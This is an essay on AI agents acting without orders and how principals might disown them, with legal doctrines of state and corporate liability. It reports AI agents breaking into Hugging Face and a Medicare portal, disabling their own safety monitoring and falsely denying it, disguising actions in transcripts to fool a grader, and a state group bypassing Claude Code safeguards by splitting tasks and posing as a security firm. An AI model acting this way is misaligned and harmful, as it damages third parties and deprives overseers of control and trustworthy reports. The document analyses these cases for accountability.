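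OpenAI's staff tried to shut the agents out in early July, which suggests that the company did not welcome this behavior. But the staff had been slow to react in June, and stronger precautions were available. After the incident, OpenAI found that giving the model the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which it used on many training runs and most internal coding work but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

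OpenAI turned off the filters because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, and filters would have lowered the result. But it could have monitored the agents without making the test any harder, so the lack of monitoring looks like haste or carelessness. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous because it put growth and speed ahead of safety, and that it misled the public about its precautions.

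California wants to hold OpenAI responsible for the agents it chose to run and the conditions in which it ran them, whether or not the company wanted the attack. An audience might likewise punish a leader for employing a known zealot. If a court accepts this argument, proof that nobody ordered the attack will not help OpenAI much.

Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed three cases of its own in July. That makes OpenAI look less unusual, but it also helps California, because the attack was easier to foresee if companies widely knew that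 agents behave this way.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior in mid-October, a month before the suit. The two figures may not count the same things, but the public may not have heard about most of these incidents.

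### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. On June 19 it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare website and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information.

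Here the agent may have inferred too much from an ordinary request. Someone who asks for research on medical spending wants good data, and an agent could take this as a reason to get data its owners have not published. Richard Helms made a larger leap of the same kind when he took pressure to get rid of Castro as permission to kill him. But Helms's superiors had asked for something hostile, whereas studying health spending doesn't require attacking anyone. It is also hard to see what OpenAI could have gained from the intrusion.

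OpenAI took much longer to tell this victim. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs, but the company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September 10. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the team documented it. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not notice it until the next day. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

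Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. He also described the intrusion in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might have been affected. Albanese identified the intruder as an AI agent, but he did not treat its independence as an excuse for the company.

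OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack within two days of its own alarm, by which time the victim had already gone public. In Australia, where the victim had apparently noticed nothing, it took 29 days. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the company may have spent part of the 29 days checking what had happened. But a firm that alone knows about an attack can choose when or whether to reveal it, as Eisenhower could not with the U-2 once the Soviets were holding the pilot.

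### Routine instructions taken as permission

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents working inside the company took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were just too determined to finish their work, but it said it had no satisfying explanation. Boone noted that California cites the discovery in its complaint.

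These cases most closely resemble the pattern the Church Committee found in the CIA, where officials treated approval of a broad aim as approval of whatever seemed to serve it. OpenAI, the agents' principal, had every reason not to want this, because the agents were working against its safeguards. But a less scrupulous principal could use an agent that reads permission into routine instructions to get a forbidden act done while leaving only the routine instruction on file.

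None of these incidents shows a company using its agents this way. But as with Strayhorn's rogue agents, every real case of an AI agent attacking someone unasked makes that excuse more believable the next time, even when a firm or government secretly ordered the attack.

### States and military commanders

A state can also use an AI agent to take hostile steps it has ordered. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent for espionage. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations worldwide and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by breaking the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it worked for a legitimate security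 firm.

People chose the targets and set these agents to work on them, so the agents did not escalate without orders. The operators deceived the agents about the purpose of the work, which is almost the reverse of hoping that they would guess what the operators wanted. China denied involvement, which is the older kind of denial. A government that denies any role in an operation has no use for the claim that its software acted alone. That claim would become useful only after investigators had traced the agents to the state beyond reasonable dispute.

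The claim would then have to fit what people knew about the agent. OpenAI's story was credible partly because its agents attacked a company for clues about a test, which no sensible person would have ordered. An agent that broke into a rival's defense ministry and sent home the documents its government wanted would look much less independent. A state would also find it hard to explain why it kept running the agent afterward. Japan's government could say that it had trouble controlling the Kwantung Army, whose troops could resist it, but a state can switch off an agent as long as it controls the computers the agent runs on.

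James Johnson sees the danger in more ordinary military use. In *The AI Commander Problem* (2022), he argues that AI could become a strategic actor even while people remain formally in charge, because people come to rely on machines they work closely with. He worries that this would shift culpability from commanders to the machine. An officer who approves an AI system's recommendation in the few seconds available has officially made the decision, but can say afterward that nobody could reasonably have overruled the system.

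Johnson's officer approved the attack, so unlike OpenAI, he cannot say that it happened without him. He can only say that his approval meant little. The experiment by Leib and colleagues suggests that this would help him somewhat, though no more than following a human adviser would. The stakes in that experiment were only a few points in a game. Johnson's argument is better as a warning about how commanders might come to see their own responsibility than as a prediction of how far others would excuse them.

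### What the records can show

An AI agent's instructions usually exist as text, and a company can store each action the agent takes along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. With so much evidence, AI agents might seem to offer little deniability. Investigators had nothing like this record for Poindexter, who briefed Reagan aloud and tore up a finding, and whose reasons for keeping quiet are known only from his own testimony.

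METR's investigation shows how useful such records can be. Its researchers used the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts to establish that the agents' instructions had not included an attack, identify the agent that first found working Hugging Face credentials, and read some agents' doubts about joining in. They estimated that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board during the week of the attack.

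The records also had gaps. When OpenAI rebuilt its software library in early July, it erased the earlier message board, and METR saw only one transcript from before then. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts to fool the grader, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained actions the agents had disguised. All the disguised actions METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that it might not have noticed if that model had misled it.

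OpenAI held all of this evidence. It chose the dates the investigation would cover, supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR said that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators need. The table compares that list with what METR had in this case.

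| What investigators need | What METR had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search the training data | None, because the origins of the behavior in training were outside the agreed scope |

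METR had this access because OpenAI agreed to it. California subpoenaed OpenAI, but alleges that the company provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Fifteen states have also demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

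Who holds the records of an agent's instructions also depends on whose computers it runs on. The group that used Claude Code for espionage left its instructions with Anthropic, an American company, which detected the operation and published an account of it. A state that ran its own model on its own machines would hold all the records, and could delete them or show only the ones that helped its case.

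Even complete records would not end deniability, because what they show best is whether anyone gave an order. This could make an agent that needs no order more attractive. In the worked example, half of all orders leaked, and an agent who acted unbidden was worth 2 to the principal on average. Suppose instead that good record-keeping brought nine in ten orders to light. When investigators found no order, the audience's belief that one existed would fall to

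0.02 / (0.02 + 0.4) ≈ 0.05

and the agent's value would rise to about 3.5. Giving an order would become much more dangerous, while a principal who had not given one could open the files and prove it.

The same records are more damaging to a principal who claims not to have known that the agent was dangerous. OpenAI's logs contained an alert on June 27 and its staff's decision to let the test continue. California can use facts like these to argue that the attack was foreseeable, even though nobody has found an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The records therefore help a principal deny that it ordered an attack, but they are also evidence that it kept a dangerous agent. Whether they help or hurt the principal overall depends on which of these the audience punishes.

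Training records could reveal more about what the principal wanted, because an AI company shapes its agents' habits itself, whereas a leader who wants a zealot has to find one. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. OpenAI reported that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the process then reinforced it. The company presents this as a mistake, and no evidence contradicts that account.

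But a company that wanted aggressive agents without asking for them could train in much the same way, by rewarding results and not looking closely at how the agents got them. Its instructions and scores might be hard to tell apart from those of a careless company. The Church Committee had the same difficulty with the Castro plots. To distinguish the two, investigators would need to know what the staff understood at the time. Staff messages from when the cheating first appeared, and the staff's reasons for letting the test run on after June 27, would probably be better evidence of intent than another thousand transcripts from the agents.

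## Which rules let a principal disown an agent

Evidence of what a company's staff understood matters only under rules that consider their state of mind. Some rules require an accuser to prove an order, so they don't cover a principal who never gave one. Others require proof that the principal controlled the operation or knew about it. Under the strictest rules, the accuser only has to show that the agent was the principal's own.

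| What an accuser has to prove | Whom such rules cover | Whether an act without orders escapes |
|---|---|---|
| An order | Private people whom a state sends on a mission | Yes |
| Control of the operation | Militias and other groups that a state supports | Usually |
| Knowledge | Executives facing criminal charges, military commanders | Only if the principal did not know and, under some rules, had no reason to know |
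| That the agent was the principal's | A state's officials, a firm's employees | No, if the agent was doing the principal's work |

### Officials who exceed their orders

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs do in their official capacity is attributable to it. An organ can be a ministry, an army unit or a single official.

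Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, even if the rest of the government disowns their actions. The commission took its model statement of the rule from the case of Caire, a French citizen. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from him, and when that failed, they took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means it gave them.

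One reason for the rule is that orders are hard to prove. The Spanish government warned in 1898 that any other rule would authorize abuse, since there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders. Paul Reuter, a French member of the International Law Commission, later argued that any other rule would negate state responsibility altogether, because it would treat states as incapable of acting unlawfully.

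By this standard, Japan was responsible for the Kwantung Army's attack at Mukden from the first night, no matter how sincerely the cabinet opposed it. Saudi Arabia was likewise responsible for the killing of Khashoggi, since the killers were its agents on an official mission. Calling the killing a "rogue operation" could only help the crown prince personally. The rule does not cover purely private acts, such as an official's assault on a neighbor in a family quarrel.

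### Militias and effective control

States are legally responsible for the conduct of private groups much less often. Under Article 8, a group's conduct is attributable to a state if the group was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it has to relate to the wrongful conduct itself.

The leading case concerned the Contras, the rebels whom Reagan's staff later supplied. Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, and the United States refused to take part in the main proceedings. In its 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, armed and organized one of the main Contra forces. It held the United States responsible for this support, for mining Nicaragua's harbors, and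 for attacks on ports and oil installations by people it paid.

But the court did not hold the United States responsible for the Contras' own alleged violations of the laws of war. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The United States had given the Contras a manual on guerrilla warfare that encouraged unlawful acts. The court condemned this encouragement by fourteen votes to one, but found no basis for treating any resulting acts as acts of the United States.

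In 1999 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*, they required only "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state equips and finances the group and coordinates or helps plan its general military activity. The state need not have directed the particular crime. The IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power* records the judges' reasoning that members of an organized group normally follow its standards and obey its leader, so controlling the group is enough. For an individual acting alone, the state would still have to give specific instructions.

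The two courts were answering somewhat different questions. The Tadić judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international to know which laws applied to one man's crimes. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test for deciding whether a state is responsible for a group's acts. It held in 2007 that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica through the Bosnian Serb forces, but had broken its duty to prevent it.

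That choice was controversial. In a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (2007), Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh called the effective control test unsuitable when a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, also defended the looser test, though he had helped create it as one of the Tadić judges.

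Al-Khasawneh's objection matters for deniability because a sponsor that shares a militia's aims has little need to direct each operation. Under the effective control test, the sponsor is also less likely to be held responsible if it doesn't. The Tadić test removes much of that advantage, but it could also make a sponsor responsible for a massacre it had tried to stop.

### Approval after the fact

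On November 1, 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's religious leader, urged students to expand "with all their might" their attacks against the United States and Israel. Three days later, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Their spokesman later cited Khomeini's message. In its judgment, *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice thought it would be going too far to treat a general declaration as authority for this particular attack. It took the same view of Khomeini's reported phone call congratulating the militants on the evening of the attack. A modern Henry II who wished aloud to be rid of a priest might therefore escape attribution for the killing, at least if the killers were not his officials.

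Iran was still responsible from the first day, because it had failed to protect the embassy. The judges compared its inaction with its response to an attack in February 1979. When attackers took the ambassador prisoner that month, the government sent guards who quickly freed him, and the prime minister later wrote to express regret and offer compensation. In November nobody intervened during an attack that lasted about three hours, despite repeated calls for help. Two days later Khomeini told militants to leave the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah, but he gave no such order to those at the American embassy.

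On November 17, 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages at the US embassy in Tehran would stay until the United States handed over the former shah. The International Court of Justice ruled that this decision, which other Iranian authorities followed, made the occupation an act of the state and the militants its agents.

Article 11 of the commission's articles generalizes from this case by making a state responsible for conduct that it accepts as its own. Approval alone is not enough, so a careful principal can praise an act without becoming responsible for it. In May 1960 Israeli intelligence officers captured Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organizers of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires. Golda Meir, the Israeli foreign minister, described them to the UN Security Council as a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that her government was involved. The commission suggested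 that when nobody can establish who gave instructions, a state's later acceptance of the act as its own may settle whether it is responsible.

### An AI agent run by a ministry or a contractor

The articles refer to persons and entities, and an AI agent is not a legal person. On the simplest reading, a ministry that runs an agent is itself acting, just as it is when it fires a missile that goes off course. One could instead treat the agent like an official who exceeded his instructions. On either reading, the state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that it had forbidden the attack.

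The ministry could still argue that it had not broken any obligation, since some obligations forbid only deliberate or careless acts. It might also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to comply. The International Law Commission's Article 23 excludes this plea if the state helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. A ministry that released an agent with a record of breaking into computers would have trouble showing that it had done neither. Even if the plea succeeded, the ministry might have to pay compensation.

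With contractors, the answer depends on what the state hired them to do.

| Who runs the AI agent | Whether the state is responsible if the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|
| A ministry or army unit | Yes |
| A firm with public powers in law, such as one that runs a prison | Yes, if it was using those powers |
| A firm hired for a particular operation | Only if the state controlled the operation or the excess was incidental to the mission |
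| A firm that the state merely funds or supplies | No, but the state answers for its own support |

A firm with public powers belongs in the second row even if the state does not supervise it. Governments told the International Law Commission that they did not want privatization to narrow the rules. But it is uncertain which activities count as public powers. Running a prison counts, while cyber espionage is harder to classify if no law authorizes the firm to conduct it.

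The third row offers the most deniability. According to the commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that the outsiders will carry them out unlawfully. Suppose a ministry pays a firm to research another country's health spending, and the firm's agent breaks into a government website, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. The ministry could say that it had asked for nothing unlawful. If it then kept and used the stolen data, the victim could argue that it had adopted the theft, since a state can adopt an act through its conduct as well as its words. But the adoption has to be clear, and it might not be if the ministry read the files and said nothing.

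### Presidents who have to sign

A state's responsibility for an act is separate from what its leader has to answer for at home. In December 1974, after newspapers reported the CIA's operations in Chile, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It barred the agency from spending money on operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to congressional committees. The president could no longer leave approval to a body like the Special Group and say he had not known.

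The amendment covered only the CIA and did not require the president to put his finding in writing. Congress tightened the rules in 1991, with Iran-Contra in mind. The president now has to put every finding in writing, within 48 hours if there is an emergency, and a finding cannot authorize anything that has already happened. Poindexter said Reagan had signed a retroactive finding of this kind for the HAWK missiles. The law applies to every part of the government, which removes the argument that the National Security Council's staff was exempt. The president also has to tell Congress about significant changes to an operation.

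But the law cannot make staff ask the president for approval. An aide who did today what Poindexter did with the diversion would break the law by running a covert action without a signed presidential finding. The missing signature would also be good evidence that the president had not known. The stricter law therefore increases the risk to an aide who stays silent, but it also makes it easier for the president to deny knowledge.

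A finding can also be vague. On September 17, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain terrorists, in a document that did not mention interrogation. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 that, according to CIA records, nobody at the agency had briefed him on its specific interrogation techniques until April 2006. Those records would have supported a denial, but Bush had already written in his memoir that he approved the techniques in 2002.

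The 1991 law does not apply to traditional military activities either, and in 2018 Congress decided that these include secret military operations in cyberspace. An American military unit could therefore run an AI agent against a foreign network without a presidential finding, though executive orders may still require approval from senior officials.

### Employers who answer for disobedient staff

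Employers face a rule much like Article 7. Under *vicarious liability*, a firm has to compensate people its employees injure while doing their work, even if the firm was not careless. In the 1862 English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, the driver of a horse-drawn bus pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. His employer had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The judges still held the company liable because he had been trying to do its business, and one of them remarked that an employer could not escape liability by giving secret instructions.

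American courts apply a similar rule to corporate crimes. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though the hotel purchasing agent who joined a boycott of suppliers had been told not to by his superiors. eBay accepted the same principle when it took responsibility for the stalking of the Steiners.

The rule has two limits that a principal could exploit. It doesn't cover an employee who acts purely for private reasons, and firms usually aren't liable for the wrongs of independent contractors. But a firm can be liable for its own carelessness if it hires or keeps on a contractor or employee it should have known was dangerous. A victim can win on that ground without showing that the firm ordered the harm.

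### Executives and commanders who did not know

The company, not its chief executive, employs the staff, so the executive answers only for what he did himself. Most serious crimes also require proof of what he knew or intended. Prosecutors could therefore penalize eBay without charging Wenig.

Some legal doctrines apply even to people who avoid knowledge. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, which is called *willful blindness*. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying.

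That manufacturer took a step to stay ignorant, but an executive whose staff keep bad news from him does not have to. If Reagan suspected nothing, he was not willfully blind. If he suspected something and merely failed to ask, a prosecutor would still have had to show that he made a deliberate effort to avoid the truth. The doctrine works best against a principal who arranges his own ignorance, and badly against one whose agent keeps him ignorant without being asked.

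Other rules require less proof of what the principal knew or intended. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court holds military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president for food contaminated by rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors only had to show that he had the authority to prevent the violation. His fine was $250. Courts mostly apply this doctrine to minor public health offenses, where a conviction without proof of intent seems less unjust.

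### Firms that blame the software

Replacing an employee with an AI agent may weaken a victim's case. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The user is responsible for a program as for any other tool, so the victim usually has to prove that somebody was careless or that the product was defective. When an employee causes the harm, the victim only has to prove that the employee did wrong at work.

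Air Canada tried to disown its chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about discounted fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia took this argument to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected that idea and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

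The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, not that a firm is responsible for everything its software does. A more careful airline might therefore have won. The ruling came from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists labor unions among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet among its opponents.

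AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that their agent acted alone, but it does not make them automatically liable. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways their makers could not foresee, and that courts might struggle to apply ideas like foreseeability and blame to them. California's suit against OpenAI is partly about whether anyone could have expected the company's agent to act as it did.

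Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, people injured by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless, though they still have to show a defect. The directive covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

### Proposals for dividing the liability

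Legal scholars have suggested ways to close the gap in liability between employees and tools. Mihailis Diamantis, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), proposed that a corporation should be liable for an algorithm as it would be for an employee if it substantially controls and benefits from the algorithm. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), argued that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a person. Neither approach requires a court to decide what the software intended.

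In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks what an agent may do when its user tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, without saying which methods are off limits or when to ask for consent. Human agents pose this problem too, but Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives, monitoring and punishment, will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability for them. Visibility would help even a victim with a good legal claim, who must first find out whose agent attacked him.

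Others would trace responsibility through the software. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, written in August after reports of AI agents escaping containment, Burgess (2026) argues that whoever accepts an input and acts on it is responsible for the result. If a language model suggests something harmful and the software around it carries it out, the fault in his view lies mainly with that software, whose owner has "ultimate responsibility". He also thinks negligent operating policies could shift the blame.

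This is less clear than it sounds, because Burgess gives the end user the "final responsibility" for using the service at all, and thinks a provider's terms and conditions can pass the duty of safe use to the user. A company could then avoid responsibility through a contract few people read. He also imagines that the law might one day treat advanced AI agents as responsible individuals. Unless such an agent had money or insurance, its victims would be worse off, as happened when some mock jurors assigned fault to an AI that could not pay.

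### What strict attribution costs

If principals were always fully responsible for what their agents did, agents that escalate without orders would lose their appeal, as in the earlier worked example. But the rule would also punish principals for their agents' real accidents, so firms might give up useful agents along with dangerous ones. Firms would also have a reason to hide accidents that the victim had not noticed, like the Medicare breach, because admitting an accident would bring the same penalty as admitting an attack.

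Strict attribution is more dangerous between states. A government that treats every intrusion by a rival's agent as a deliberate attack may retaliate for a software error, and the rival may see the retaliation as unprovoked. A third party could deliberately provoke such a conflict by hijacking one state's agent and using it against another. It is uncertain whether a state is responsible for a hijacked agent, and discovering the hijacking could take weeks.

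One reply is to separate compensation from retaliation. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space has to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. In January 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981, and there were no reprisals. But a satellite crash is easier to accept as an accident than an agent stealing files.

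Compensation can still deter the principal, since even a modest penalty removed its gain in the worked example. If compensation were the only penalty, the agent would be worth 4 − 0.5*C* to the principal, where *C* is the payment for each act, so a payment of 8 would remove the gain. If investigators traced only half of the acts to the principal, the payment would have to be 16. Compensation also depends on what the victim lost, which may be much less than the principal gained. For example, a state that obtained a rival's missile designs would be willing to pay for repairs to the rival's servers.

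The law of state responsibility also limits retaliation. It allows *countermeasures*, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force, such as suspending a treaty obligation. A state may use them only to make the other state stop and repair the harm. Responsibility for an accident does not by itself justify an armed response. A government that believes it is under attack might not wait for a legal opinion, so these limits work better if the principal quickly admits what happened.

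There is a case for a separate duty to investigate and disclose. In the Nicaragua judgment, the court found the United States in breach both for laying mines and for failing to warn shipping about them. If hiding an attack were punished more heavily than the attack itself, an honest firm would gain by reporting an accident early, and a dishonest one would risk more by staying silent.

Courts can also draw conclusions from missing evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the area, and inferred that Albania must have known about the mines. Al-Khasawneh wanted similar treatment for Serbia, which had given the court only edited copies of its defense council's documents. A state or firm that holds all of an AI agent's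 records is in much the same position. If it refused to produce them, a court could presume that they would count against it. That presumption would be unfair to a state with real secrets to protect, so the court might first offer to examine the records in private.

Holding principals liable for choosing or keeping a dangerous agent would spare more of the innocent ones. This resembles the old common-law rule that a dog's owner had to pay for a bite if he already knew the dog was dangerous. The International Law Commission similarly noted that if officials' misconduct is recurrent, the state should have known about it and taken steps to prevent it, so it matters less whether each act was official or private.

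Such a rule usually excuses the first attack, when nobody has had any warning, and that may be enough for a principal who wants only one hostile act. This weakness is smaller with AI agents in one respect, because thousands of firms may run copies of the same model, and disclosing one copy's attack would warn all of them. But developers release new models every few months, and a firm could say each time that it had no experience with the latest one. Courts could count the conduct of earlier models from the same developer as a warning, though a developer that had fixed the problem would then need some way to prove it.
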